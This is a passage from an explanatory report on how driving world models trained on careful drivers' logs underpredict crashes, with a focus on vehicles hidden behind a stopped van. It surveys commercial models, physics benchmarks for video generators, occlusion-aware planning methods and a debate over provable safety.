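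Policies that imitate drivers can make a related mistake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a well-known case in which the dashboard is visible in the training images. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on an indicator light, so the policy may learn to brake when the light is on rather than when there is a hazard.

A network may also respond too little to the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) examines world models trained on expert behaviour in simple simulated tasks, such as moving between two rooms or inserting a peg, and measures how much their predictions change when the recorded action is replaced with others. The predictions changed less where the expert nearly always did the same thing. If almost every driver slows near vans, a driving model may learn to predict the outcome from the van alone and largely ignore a command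 to go fast. This error differs from inferring a clear street from the fast pass, but it has the same cause, and either error can leave the crash out of the rollout.

The risk of being hit from behind can disappear from the predictions in a similar way. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped behind the van and another car approaches from the rear. A logged driver who sees in the mirror that this car isn't slowing may roll forward or pull out of its way. So when the ego vehicle stays put for four seconds in the recordings, it is mostly because the approaching driver braked. Given "stay put" as the trajectory, a model trained on these recordings will predict that the approaching car brakes, and a planner using the model will rate abrupt stops as safe.

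These arguments and toy problems show that the error can occur and which way it tends to go when drivers are careful. Measuring how large it is in a video model trained on real logs requires tests on recordings that end in crashes.

### What a planner needs to know

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) applies the distinction to safety assurance, the work of building justified confidence that a system is safe enough. In Zou's example, a predictive model has learned that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision. But engineers need to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse or the sensors become less reliable, and Zou argues that this takes a causal model. Drivers' caution strengthens the example. People tend to slow down in fog, so their logs reflect the risk of fog at the speeds they chose, and a car that doesn't slow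 down faces a different risk. Zou proposes a structural causal world model as an alternative, but has so far only announced it in this article, without a design or results.

A planner needs no causal model if it keeps going exactly when the logged drivers would have. The conditional figure of 0.11 per cent is then the right forecast. But to do that, the planner would need the cues the drivers responded to. Suppose it lacks them and keeps going as often as drivers do overall, which is 93.2 per cent of the time. It will then keep going just as often when a car is about to pull out, and will meet that car at full speed on 1.86 per cent of all approaches, compared with 0.1 per cent for the drivers it imitates.

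Planning can be too optimistic even when the model's probabilities are correct. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines systems that learn a single model of actions and outcomes, then search it for the sequence with the highest reward. Such a search selects how the world responds as well as what the car does. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to 6 or 4, also with equal probability. The first is worth 0 on average and the second 5, but the search picks the first because its best outcome is 10.

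In the researchers' simplest driving test, the self-driving car follows another car that brakes hard half the time and speeds up the other half, with no warning. Decision Transformer, one of the systems they tested, chooses actions to match a requested reward. When they requested the highest reward in the data, it crashed every time the car ahead braked. When they requested a more typical reward, it didn't crash but drove too slowly when the road was clear.

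The researchers' own system learns the policy and the world separately. It generates up to 256 combinations of the car's behaviour and the world's response, then follows the behaviour whose worst outcome is the least bad. It never crashed in this test and scored 78.5, almost the same as the 78.6 of the best controller used to collect the data. Its advantage was smaller in dense simulated town traffic, where it completed 96.3 per cent of routes, compared with 95.3 per cent for plain imitation and 89.0 per cent for a search through a joint model. A cautious reinforcement learning method with no world model completed 99.0 per cent. On a harder set of routes with lane changes, the separated system scored 68.5 and imitation 51.7, but a Decision Transformer scored 70.4 after the researchers tuned its requested reward by hand.

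Preparing for the worst outcome would also protect a planner from part of the laundering problem. The search ignores how probable each future is, so a second car that the model generates too rarely still affects the plan as much as one generated at the right rate. But this works only if the car is among the futures the search considers. This system had at most 16 world responses to cover everything other road users might do, and those are unlikely to include a car that appears in one logged pass out of 900.

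### Rollouts that have to end well

comma.ai conditions its world model on the future deliberately. The company wants its policy to learn to recover from small mistakes, such as drifting half a metre to the left, and recordings of good drivers contain few examples of that. The world model therefore has two outputs: the next camera images, and a plan for how to drive from the current position. It learns the plan from the paths that people drove. According to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, a model with access only to the past doesn't recover after a deviation, for the same reason that a purely imitative policy doesn't. The engineers solve this by also giving it images from later in the recording, which they call future anchoring. The model then generates images and plans that lead from the displaced position back to the place where the recorded car ended up.

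The method reached customers' cars in two stages. In the release that *openpilot 0.10* describes, the world model supplied the plans, replacing a hand-coded planner, while an older simulator that shifts the viewpoint of real images supplied the video. In 0.11 the world model supplies both. That model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving. Each training sample consists of two seconds of past video, one second of future video and up to seven seconds in between for the model to generate, at five frames a second. During a rollout, the policy drives while the program disturbs its steering, acceleration and braking, and the policy learns to reproduce the plan the world model outputs at each moment.

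The method assumes that the recorded drive ended well, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the car can safely reach that ending from wherever the disturbance has put it, and that nothing else on the road will prevent this. In some of comma.ai's published examples, the model makes the generated images match the anchor by having the car change lanes, and in others by turning a traffic light green. If the last second of video shows the car beyond the junction, the model has to generate a light that lets the car through.

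In the van example, the anchor is a view of the street beyond the van from an undamaged car. That view rules out a collision with the second car, so a model that follows its anchor will not generate one, however fast the policy approaches. Ortega and colleagues describe this problem for goals in general. Choosing a goal is an action, so a model that conditions on the goal draws false conclusions about hidden facts, here, that nothing is about to pull out.

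The way comma.ai uses the rollouts reduces this danger. The policy copies plans derived from human driving, so if people slow down near stopped vans, the policy should learn to slow down too. It receives no reward for progress and does not search for the fastest trajectory that avoids a crash. The disturbances in the published demonstrations are also modest, such as a shift of half a metre or a metre to one side. A reinforcement learning algorithm rewarded for progress in the same rollouts could learn to pass every van at full speed without ever being penalised.

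But imitation doesn't give the policy all the information behind the plan it copies. The world model that suggests the plan has data on how the scene ends, while the policy has only the last two seconds of video. If the recorded driver went past the van because the way was clear, the plan is to go, and the policy learns to go in any scene where its video looks the same. It will then behave much like the imitator that keeps going on 93.2 per cent of approaches without distinguishing the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

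This matters more with fully generated video, because the policy in 0.11 also learns to speed up and slow down in the anchored rollouts, whereas the older simulator could show only small changes of speed. comma.ai reports that the new policy reacts noticeably better to parked cars and that customers leave its learned speed control on more often than before. Neither observation measures how the policy deals with a car it can't see. To check how well version 0.10 detects a stopped car ahead, the company ran 25 scenarios in CARLA, a conventional simulator in which no recorded ending guarantees that the ego vehicle arrives safely.

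## Whether a model can predict events it has rarely or never seen

Companies have published generated videos of tornadoes, wrong-way trucks and other events that their cars have rarely or never recorded. These videos show that a model can generate a rare event when an engineer asks for it. But a planner deciding whether to pass a stopped van needs the model to predict a crash without being asked, when the scene and the proposed trajectory lead to one. Crashes also have to appear in the model's rollouts about as often as they would on a real street.

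### Rendering, predicting and giving the right probability

Suppose an engineer gives a model an image of the van, a full-speed trajectory for the ego vehicle and a path that takes the second car out in front of it. The model generates a convincing collision. The engineer then reruns the model from a moment when half of the second car is already in the lane, with the same trajectory but without the second car's path. The car fades away and the ego vehicle drives through the place where it was. Such a model can render the crash when given the second car's path but can't predict it without that path. A planner has to use the model without the path, because on a real road nobody knows the other driver's path in advance.

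*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests rendering and prediction separately. For rendering, a program rerouted a vehicle or pedestrian into conflict with the ego vehicle in 158 nuScenes scenes, and the researchers gave their model the new path as a series of boxes in the image. The generated vehicles moved sideways by about 96 per cent of the commanded amount and the pedestrians by about 84 per cent. For prediction, the researchers removed the boxes, so the model had to predict the other road user's motion from one image and the ego trajectory. They couldn't run this test on recent generators built for crash videos, because those generators don't accept an ego trajectory.

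Written prompts make the difference even harder to see. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because of the dynamics of the scene or simply because the prompt called for it.

Getting the probability right is harder still. In the running example, if no sensor can detect the second car, the correct forecast is a car in 1 pass out of 500. A model that showed the car in 1 rollout out of 10 would overstate the risk fiftyfold, and a planner using that model might slow to a crawl beside every parked van. The model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* could easily err in this direction, since crash clips make up 41 per cent of its training samples. The researchers drew only one rollout per scene, so they measured how many scenes the model generates a crash in, but not how likely it is to generate one in any given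 scene.

Checking a probability takes a lot of computation. To estimate a probability p to within a quarter of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, one needs roughly

n = (1.96 / 0.25)² × (1 − p) / p

rollouts, which is about 31,000 for a 1-in-500 event. This model takes 23 seconds per rollout on one graphics card, so a single scene with a single trajectory would occupy the card for about eight days.

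### The case for broad pretraining

A model can learn from more than driving logs. In pretraining, developers train it on a large and varied collection of video, then adapt it to driving. Waymo argues for this approach in its February 2026 announcement of the Waymo World Model, saying that most simulation models in the industry are trained from scratch on only the road data their makers collect, which limits their experience. Waymo instead started from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on an extremely large and diverse set of videos. Further training then taught the model to produce lidar data as well.

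The argument is good on its face. Careful drivers rarely hit anything, but general video presumably contains many collisions between footballers, skiers, shopping trolleys and cars filmed by bystanders. A model that has learned from these that two solid objects on converging paths will collide doesn't need an example involving the ego vehicle. Most of these videos also don't show a careful driver's choices, so they don't teach the model that the street ahead is clear whenever a car keeps its speed. The van scene is also mostly familiar, since cars pull out from the kerb and vans block the view in any city, and the model only has to combine the two.

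This can help a planner only if the general model has learned how things move as well as how they look, and keeps that knowledge through later training on logs in which nearly every conflict ends safely.

### What the companies have published

Waymo's engineers control their model through driving inputs, the layout of the scene (including traffic signals and other road users' behaviour) and written prompts. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a reckless driver leaving the road, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo says that prompts can generate entire scenes like these. The examples are therefore impressive evidence that the model can render rare events, but not that it can predict them, because a planner on an ordinary street has no prompt that mentions a hidden car.

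The driving inputs come closer to a test of prediction. Waymo wants to use them to find out, for example, whether its car could safely have driven on in a past situation instead of yielding. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done, which the log doesn't contain. To support this use, Waymo shows that the generated images stay realistic when the new route departs from the recorded one, while images from methods that reconstruct a scene from recorded views do not. But a model in which the other driver always gives way could produce equally realistic images. The announcement contains demonstrations but no measurements of whether simulated road users move or collide as real ones would.

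Waymo's model can convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo illustrates this feature with scenic drives in Norway and Death Valley, but it may be more useful for hazards missing from driving data. People share many dashcam videos of crashes, and engineers could compare the model's prediction with the known ending of each video.

Wayve, a British company, offers similar controls. Its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which engineers can set the weather, the road layout, the ego vehicle's speed, and the position, orientation and size of other road users. GAIA-3, released in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that it can generate safety-critical "what-if" scenarios and that its larger size enables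 "a more faithful representation of real-world physics and causality". The larger size and additional data are reasons to expect better physics, but tests are needed to confirm it. EVMagz mentions early internal tests that matched real driving more closely, which is more relevant evidence, though it comes from Wayve itself.

Elluswamy presented Tesla's neural simulator in a talk in October 2025. According to a summary by the Tesla commentator Merritt, testers can add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, replay past failures, and drive through the generated world themselves in near real time. Adding a pedestrian again only requires rendering. Replays could reveal more, because Tesla knows how the original event ended. If the software that failed drives through the same scene many times in the simulator and never fails, the simulator has probably removed the hazard. Longport repeats a claim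 that the simulator can give the software the equivalent of 500 years of human driving in a day. That figure describes the amount of driving generated. If the simulator never generates the second car coming out, more driving won't add that event.

NVIDIA released Cosmos 3, a general world model for robots and vehicles, in June 2026. Its training data included 400 million real and synthetic videos and recordings of human and robot actions, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). NVIDIA's *How Cosmos 3 Helps Physical AI Think Before It Acts* gives an example similar to the van scene, in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. In its release notes, NVIDIA claims "state-of-the-art physics accuracy" among open models. The company also uses Cosmos for a driving simulator, which *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents as a way to run closed-loop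 tests of policies in rare scenarios. Anyone can download Cosmos 3, unlike the Waymo and Tesla models, and some outside researchers have tested its physics.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Leaderboard positions such as NVIDIA's are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can predict events it has rarely or never seen. Controlled experiments, in which researchers know exactly what should happen next, are more informative.

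### Learning rules or copying cases

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind that later work still cites. The researchers used a physics simulator to make videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding and a ball falling in a parabola. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. Some test videos used speeds and sizes that were new but within the training range (in-distribution), while others used values outside it (out-of-distribution).

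Within the range covered by its training videos, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, predicted the rolling ball's speed with an average error of 0.012. This was almost perfect, since measuring the real videos in the same way gives an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models helped only within the range.

Models trained only on fast balls tended to make slow ones speed up. When the researchers added mirrored videos to the training data, a slow ball rolling to the right sometimes reversed direction. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying the rule that a ball keeps its speed. In driving logs, when a car nears an obstacle, the driver usually brakes or the obstacle moves away. A model that copies the closest example will generate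 one of these endings, even when the trajectory it receives contains no braking.

A third set of tests used new combinations of familiar objects. Each video showed a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object falling and hitting one another. There are 70 ways to choose the four, and the researchers reserved 10 of them for testing. When the model was trained on 6 combinations, human judges found 67 per cent of its test videos physically wrong. That fell to 18 per cent with 30 combinations and 10 per cent with 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, but results on familiar combinations barely changed, so variety probably mattered more than quantity.

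This is encouraging for part of the van problem, since a car coming out from behind a van is a new combination of things that logs contain separately. It is less encouraging for the collision itself, because the gap between the ego vehicle and another object never shrinks to zero in safe logs, as it does in a crash. When Kang and colleagues left some speeds out of the colliding-ball data, models performed well if the missing speeds were within the range of the training data and badly if they were outside it. Crash clips extend that range to include gaps of zero, which may be why a few thousand of them can make a large difference.

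Kang and colleagues trained their video generators from scratch so that no other data could influence the results. Their work shows how narrow training data affects a model, but it does not test whether pretraining would help.

General video models are trained much more broadly but still make many physical errors. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) tested twelve leading generators, five of them proprietary, and found that they still had trouble with realistic motion and physical plausibility. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art models frequently break physical laws. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models learn regularities that correlate with physics, such as that objects generally fall, without enforcing the laws. In the benchmark *Apple-π* (2026), models did worse when several laws applied in sequence than when only one did,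 and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. A crash at the van involves such a sequence, because the second car accelerates, one or both drivers may brake, and their resulting speeds determine how the cars hit.

*LikePhys* (2025) comes closest to testing the probabilities a model assigns. It measures how often a model gives a higher likelihood to a physically valid video than to an invalid one. Models did best on optical effects and worse on conservation of momentum and mass. Scores varied most between models on whether objects persist over time, including when they are hidden. A perfect score would still not show that a model gives the right probability to a car pulling out, since a car pulling out and a street staying empty both obey physics.

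A model may also have learned more about physics than its videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal states of video models can be used to tell whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the models' own videos violate the same physical laws. If so, a modest amount of further training might be enough to make the videos reflect that knowledge.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They had six pretrained video models, including the smaller version of Cosmos 3, generate videos of a lamp swinging from a ceiling during an earthquake. At first none produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The researchers then trained small added modules on 5,206 simulated videos, leaving the original weights unchanged. After this training, the lamp swung most strongly at the right frequency in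 all six models' videos. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five models, including Cosmos, also reproduced a subtler law, that a pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. This effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos.

For comparison, the researchers trained two models on the same videos without a pretrained generator. On cases like those in training, these two models had about half the error of Wan, the best of the six pretrained models. But when the researchers hung three objects in the scene, both models merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the three objects separate. Pretraining had let the models apply what they learned from narrow data to scenes unlike that data, as a driving model needs to do with rare conflicts.

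The experiments also show a limit of pretraining. When Li and colleagues supplied a single image of a lamp held 60 degrees to one side, two of the six models kept the lamp still in every trial. Given two seconds of real swinging, the same models continued the motion correctly. They had learned how the lamp swings but could not infer from one image that it was about to move.

The model did even worse with sudden impacts. The researchers also trained Wan on a block that rocks on the floor and loses some of its turning speed each time it lands. The model reproduced only 31 per cent of that loss, and less than half even when it was given the true earlier frames. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because an impact is so brief, while the forces on a pendulum act throughout the swing. For planning, a rollout has to show that two cars collide, but it doesn't have to show accurately how the metal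 crumples.

### What Vista and GEM imply about pretraining

Two open driving models, *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024), allow a rough check of the pretraining argument on real crashes. Both started from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator, so neither fits Waymo's description of models that learn only from driving. Vista then trained on 1,740 hours of driving, and GEM on 3,211 hours of driving, about 1,000 hours of people's activities filmed from their own viewpoint and 27 hours of drone footage. Yet *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports that, starting half a second before real crashes, the two models generated a collision in only about a tenth of scenes.

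Broad pretraining followed by ordinary driving data was therefore not enough for these models. The model that the same researchers trained partly on crash clips also started from Stable Video Diffusion, and it generated the collision far more often. The other main difference is its training loss, which gives extra weight to the parts of the image that show other road users. When the researchers tested that loss separately, they measured rendering, so it is unclear how much of the better prediction came from the clips and how much from the loss.

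One possible reason the pretraining didn't help more is that Stable Video Diffusion never learned enough about moving traffic. Gao and colleagues found that it generated implausible motion in driving scenes before they adapted it. Another is that the driving data overwrote what it had learned. Vista's first training phase changed the pretrained weights, whereas Li and colleagues kept them fixed throughout. Running the same scenes through the generator before and after the driving phase would help decide between these explanations, although the original generator can't take an ego trajectory as input.

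The crash test may also understate what Vista can do, because it gave every model only one frame. Gao and colleagues designed Vista to accept up to three consecutive frames, so that it could estimate the speed and acceleration of other objects. The motionless lamps show how much the missing frames can matter. But the crash-trained model also received only one frame, so the missing frames can't fully explain Vista's result.

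These failure rates are not a reliable guide to the commercial models. Stable Video Diffusion dates from 2023 and generates 25 frames at a time. Cosmos 3 and Genie 3 are much newer and may have learned far more about collisions from their training data. In Kang and colleagues' recombination tests, a larger model cut the share of implausible videos from 24 to 10 per cent on the same data, so size can help with some kinds of novelty. Companies may also have added crashes during later training, as Xiaomi did, and they have fleet recordings that the academic teams lacked.

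Vista and GEM show that starting from a broad video model doesn't always remove the bias. A company that relies on pretraining should therefore test its own model on real pre-crash recordings, without prompts or prescribed paths for the other cars. Waymo's announcement doesn't include such a test. The better results of Li and colleagues make it plausible that a model would pass, but a lamp on a black background is much simpler than a city street.

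Pretraining is least likely to correct the probabilities. People often upload a drive because something happened in it, and films stage crashes, so general video probably contains far too many collisions per hour of driving. Training on logs then moves the predicted frequency towards what followed the choices of careful drivers. On the busier street described earlier, a car pulls out in 2 per cent of approaches, but drivers who kept going encountered a car pulling out only 0.11 per cent of the time. Mixing the two sources could give the right frequency only by luck.

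Developers could instead use the world model to generate the possible outcomes and estimate their probabilities separately. For the van, they could count how often a car pulled out across all logged approaches, whether the driver kept going or held back. This gives the correct 2 per cent on the busier street, but only because the second driver there pulls out equally often whatever the ego vehicle does.

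## Cars hidden behind a stopped vehicle

A planner about to pass the van needs a probability that a car is standing behind it, a range of ways that car could move, and rollouts that show it pulling out about as often as it really does. The rate of 1 in 500 in the running example combines two uncertainties. Suppose a car is hidden behind the van in 1 pass out of 10, and 1 hidden car in 50 pulls out just as the ego vehicle comes level:

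p(pulls out) = p(car hidden) × p(pulls out | car hidden) = 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500

A busy row of parking spaces makes it more likely that a car is hidden behind a stopped van, while exhaust drifting out from behind the van makes it more likely that the car is about to move. If it does, the driver may edge out and stop, or accelerate straight across the lane.

### Why the most likely future is an empty street

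Some planners, like the one Jia and colleagues built, use a single predicted future for each candidate trajectory. If a hidden car appears in 1 of every 500 passes, a well-calibrated model will give that event a probability of 1 in 500, but its most likely future will still be an empty street.

A model's most likely future can leave out a hidden car that will probably pull out. Suppose the car pulls out 60 per cent of the time, and is equally likely to do so early, midway or late as the self-driving car passes the stopped vehicle. Each of these three futures has a probability of 20 per cent, and the car stays put in the other 40 per cent, so the single most likely future has nothing in the lane. Averaging the futures gives a blurred or half-emerged car that matches none of them.

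A planner has to weigh unlikely futures by how bad they are. If one pass in 500 would end in a crash, and slowing down prevents it but adds three seconds to every pass, then preventing one crash takes 500 × 3 seconds, or 25 minutes, of delay. A crash is obviously worse than that, so the planner should slow down on every pass.

If an engineer draws many rollouts, some will include the car, but most of the computation is wasted, since 82 per cent of batches of 100 would still not show it pulling out. An engineer could instead put a car behind the van in every rollout, let the model generate what the car does, and multiply the resulting collision rate by 1/10, the probability that a car is there. Only 13 per cent of batches would then miss the car pulling out. But that probability has to come from another source, such as a count of parked cars.

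### Remembering a car and allowing for one

The system has to remember the second car if the ego vehicle's cameras recorded it driving in behind the van. If the car parked there an hour ago, the system has to allow for a car it has never detected. Most recent research is about memory.

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines object permanence for driving as the requirement that a road user, once observed, stays in the system's representation while the sensors can't detect it. About 30 per cent of the road users in nuScenes are undetectable at any given moment. Standard practice removes their labels and counts any prediction of them as a false alarm, which trains a model to drop them. SparseDrive, an existing driving system, scored 0 for detecting these road users, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers restored the missing labels and added a memory component that carries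 earlier detections forward, the score rose to 0.249. Restoring the labels alone raised it only to 0.021, and adding the memory component alone left it at 0.

The planning results are weaker. In 600 scenes where a hidden road user came near the ego vehicle's path, the rate of planned collisions fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these are percentages, as elsewhere in the paper, the difference is less than one scene. The researchers also filled in the parts of each path that were out of view by assuming fairly continuous motion, and they excluded sudden hidden manoeuvres, which would include a parked driver pulling out.

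General video models also lose track of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts abstract features of video. They compared its prediction for the hidden region with two versions of the scene, one with the ball and one without. For one size of the model, the prediction was at first closer to the version with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it was not closer to that version in any scene. An older Cosmos model from NVIDIA kept track of a stationary hidden object for over two seconds but lost track of one carried inside a moving container.

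Further training helped, but one version trained on natural video mostly predicted that the ball had stopped where it disappeared. In traffic, a model making this error would predict that a cyclist who rode behind a van never comes out the other side. The scenes were simple renderings, so the times don't apply to driving, but the experiment shows that a model can follow visible objects well and still lose track of hidden ones.

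### Phantoms, reachable positions and speed

Older methods account for hidden road users by placing a hypothetical car or pedestrian at the edge of the visible area, which the planner treats as real. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls these phantom agents and assumes that phantom vehicles stay on the road and follow their lane. In the van example, the phantom is a car whose bumper is just out of view.

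A single phantom makes only one movement. A stricter method computes the forward reachable set, which contains every state the hidden road user could reach within a given time. If the second car starts from rest and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it can be up to t² metres further out after t seconds, which is 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two.

According to *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), calculating the set exactly can take too long even for simple motion. The paper instead divides the space into a grid and deliberately makes the set larger than necessary, which errs on the side of safety. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses such sets in a planner that always keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre available. It also suggests tracking hidden areas over time. If the ego vehicle saw that the area behind the van was empty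 a second ago, the set only needs to include cars that could have arrived since then.

The simplest method limits speed to what the car can see. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², that is 5 + 8.3, or about 13.3 metres. Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within a distance d:

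v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If the second car's bumper could first appear when the ego vehicle is 5 metres away, the limit is 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. At 2 metres it is 2.7 m/s, about twice walking pace.

Reachable sets can permit more speed because they account for how quickly the second car can move. At 10 m/s the ego vehicle covers its stopping distance in 1.33 seconds if it doesn't brake, and in that time the second car can come out about 1.8 metres. A planner using reachable sets would reject the pass if the ego vehicle left a gap of only 1 metre. Leaving a wider gap, slowing down or choosing a path with a better view would help. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) calls the last of these active perception.

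All these methods allow for a hidden car even if no log contains one, which is a big advantage over a learned model. Their drawback is that the ego vehicle slows down beside every parked van, including on streets where nobody ever pulls out. They also protect mainly against hazards ahead. The 2021 paper calls the ability to stop in time a weak guarantee, since someone else may hit the stopped car. In the second version of the van scene, where a driver approaching from behind fails to brake, stopping can cause the crash.

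The two approaches can be combined because a learned model can distinguish a quiet street from a busy one. According to the 2018 paper, better prediction should let a car pass quickly where a conflict is unlikely and slow down earlier where it is likely, with the fail-safe manoeuvre available in both cases. An error in the learned probability would then make the ride slower or less comfortable. If the planner can use the probability to override the fail-safe manoeuvre, the same error can cause a crash.

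### When the lead car swerves

A moving car can hide a hazard too. In a cut-out, the ego vehicle follows a lead car, which swerves out of the lane at the last moment and reveals a stationary car ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind the lead car. With the same reaction time and braking as before, it needs 90 metres to stop. If the lead car moves aside when its rear is 20 metres from the stationary car, the ego vehicle has only 80 metres and hits the stationary car at about 11 m/s.

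UN Regulation 157, which sets approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, includes a test of this situation. The system has to avoid a stationary obstacle, such as a car, motorcycle or pedestrian, that becomes visible after the vehicle ahead swerves to avoid it. The test can show that a car brakes for an obstacle once it is visible, but not what probability the car's world model assigned to an obstacle being there beforehand.

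Before the swerve, the model can reasonably treat the lead car's steady speed as evidence that the lane is clear, because the lead driver can see the lane ahead. The ego vehicle's planned speed is not such evidence. But a distracted lead driver also holds a steady speed until the swerve, so a correct model would still include a stationary car in some rollouts. The swerve should then sharply raise the probability of a stationary car, even before the sensors detect one.

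### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes

In 2017, the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for avoiding blame for a crash. One rule, for areas of limited visibility, requires a car to be able to accelerate throughout its reaction time, then brake, and still stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² while reacting, the 13.3 metres in the earlier calculation increases to about 15.8 metres.

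The braking deceleration of 6 m/s² is a stated assumption, so anyone who thinks it is too optimistic for a wet road can change it and recalculate.

People disagree about how much such rules prove. David Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, argued in 2024 that engineers could build a car that is provably safe in a limited sense. They would verify its basic software, measure how often its sensors fail, and use simple verified code to block any output of the neural network that breaks the RSS rules. Manheim originally wrote that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

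A commenter named Oliver called this plainly false, because the road may be more slippery than the car estimates, the software may misread the road's layout, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. Oliver argued that a proof about a simplified world leaves out the hardest step, applying it to the real one. Manheim replied that safety among many road users means not causing harm, changed "have" to "cause" in the claim, and added exceptions, including one for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car away from a crossing.

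Oliver was right about the original sentence. The narrower claim is defensible, but it is about blame, and a planner's world model has to predict collisions regardless of who is at fault. The exception for pedestrians also excludes many of the most important hidden hazards.

Another commenter doubted that the blocking code could work, expecting it either to restrict the car too much or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that, unless the car is changing lanes, the code essentially has to limit only the car's speed. That check can be as simple as applying the stopping-distance formula, but the car still has to estimate the road's grip and the distance to the hidden area.

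Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised a more basic problem. A controller can be cautious about an unfamiliar hazard only if the perception system registers its own uncertainty. Such hazards include toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented kinds of personal transport. To detect them, the system needs an internal representation that separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and Dietterich believes no one can guarantee such a representation. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved."

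Manheim accepted this as a general claim but denied that it undermines the narrow one. Dietterich then suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim changed the post's title to match.

Dietterich's point applies to both explicit and learned methods. If engineers assume that hidden pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, the reachable set won't cover a child on an electric scooter moving at 6 m/s. A learned model trained on data without scooters may also miss the child. After a crash, though, engineers using the explicit method can find the number that was wrong. Dietterich also recommended continuing to monitor systems in use for anomalies and near misses, which would help with either kind of error.

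### Learned driving models on hidden hazards

Ordinary driving logs contain very few usable tests of a hidden hazard. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) replayed 33,648 Waymo logs with a simulated reference car and found only three suitable conflicts with a hidden road user. They therefore added hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to the recorded traffic. Their method sets when a hazard becomes visible and when it would hit the reference car, so they could vary the warning time without changing where or when the conflict occurs.

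A car can pass some of their tests only by anticipating the hazard. In each of these, the researchers searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres and found none that would save the reference car once the hazard was visible, but at least one that would have worked with an earlier view. The table gives results for 61 such pedestrian tests and 31 such vehicle tests. The distances are medians over four seconds with the hazard removed.

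| Planner | Pedestrian collisions | Distance | Vehicle collisions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule-based | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Rule-based, driving slower | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Rule-based, with phantom hazards | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |
| PDM-Closed, which compares several proposals | 83.8% | 41.1 m | 69.4% | 60.8 m |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 73.9% | 45.6 m | 90.3% | 63.7 m |

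The basic planner fails every time, almost by design, because it drives much like the reference car. Phantom hazards prevented most of the collisions, but driving slower prevented more. With pedestrians, the slower planner also drove farther than the one with phantoms. With vehicles, the planner with phantoms made much faster progress than the slower one but had a few more collisions, which is the trade-off one would hope for.

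LatentDriver's collision rate doesn't measure how well it allows for hidden hazards, because it collided just as often when the researchers made the obstructing vehicles transparent. This is probably because its input covers only an area of 80 by 20 metres, which can leave out a visible hazard. In separate tests, it collided more often when it had more warning time, apparently because with less warning it had avoided some collisions only by passing before the hazard arrived.

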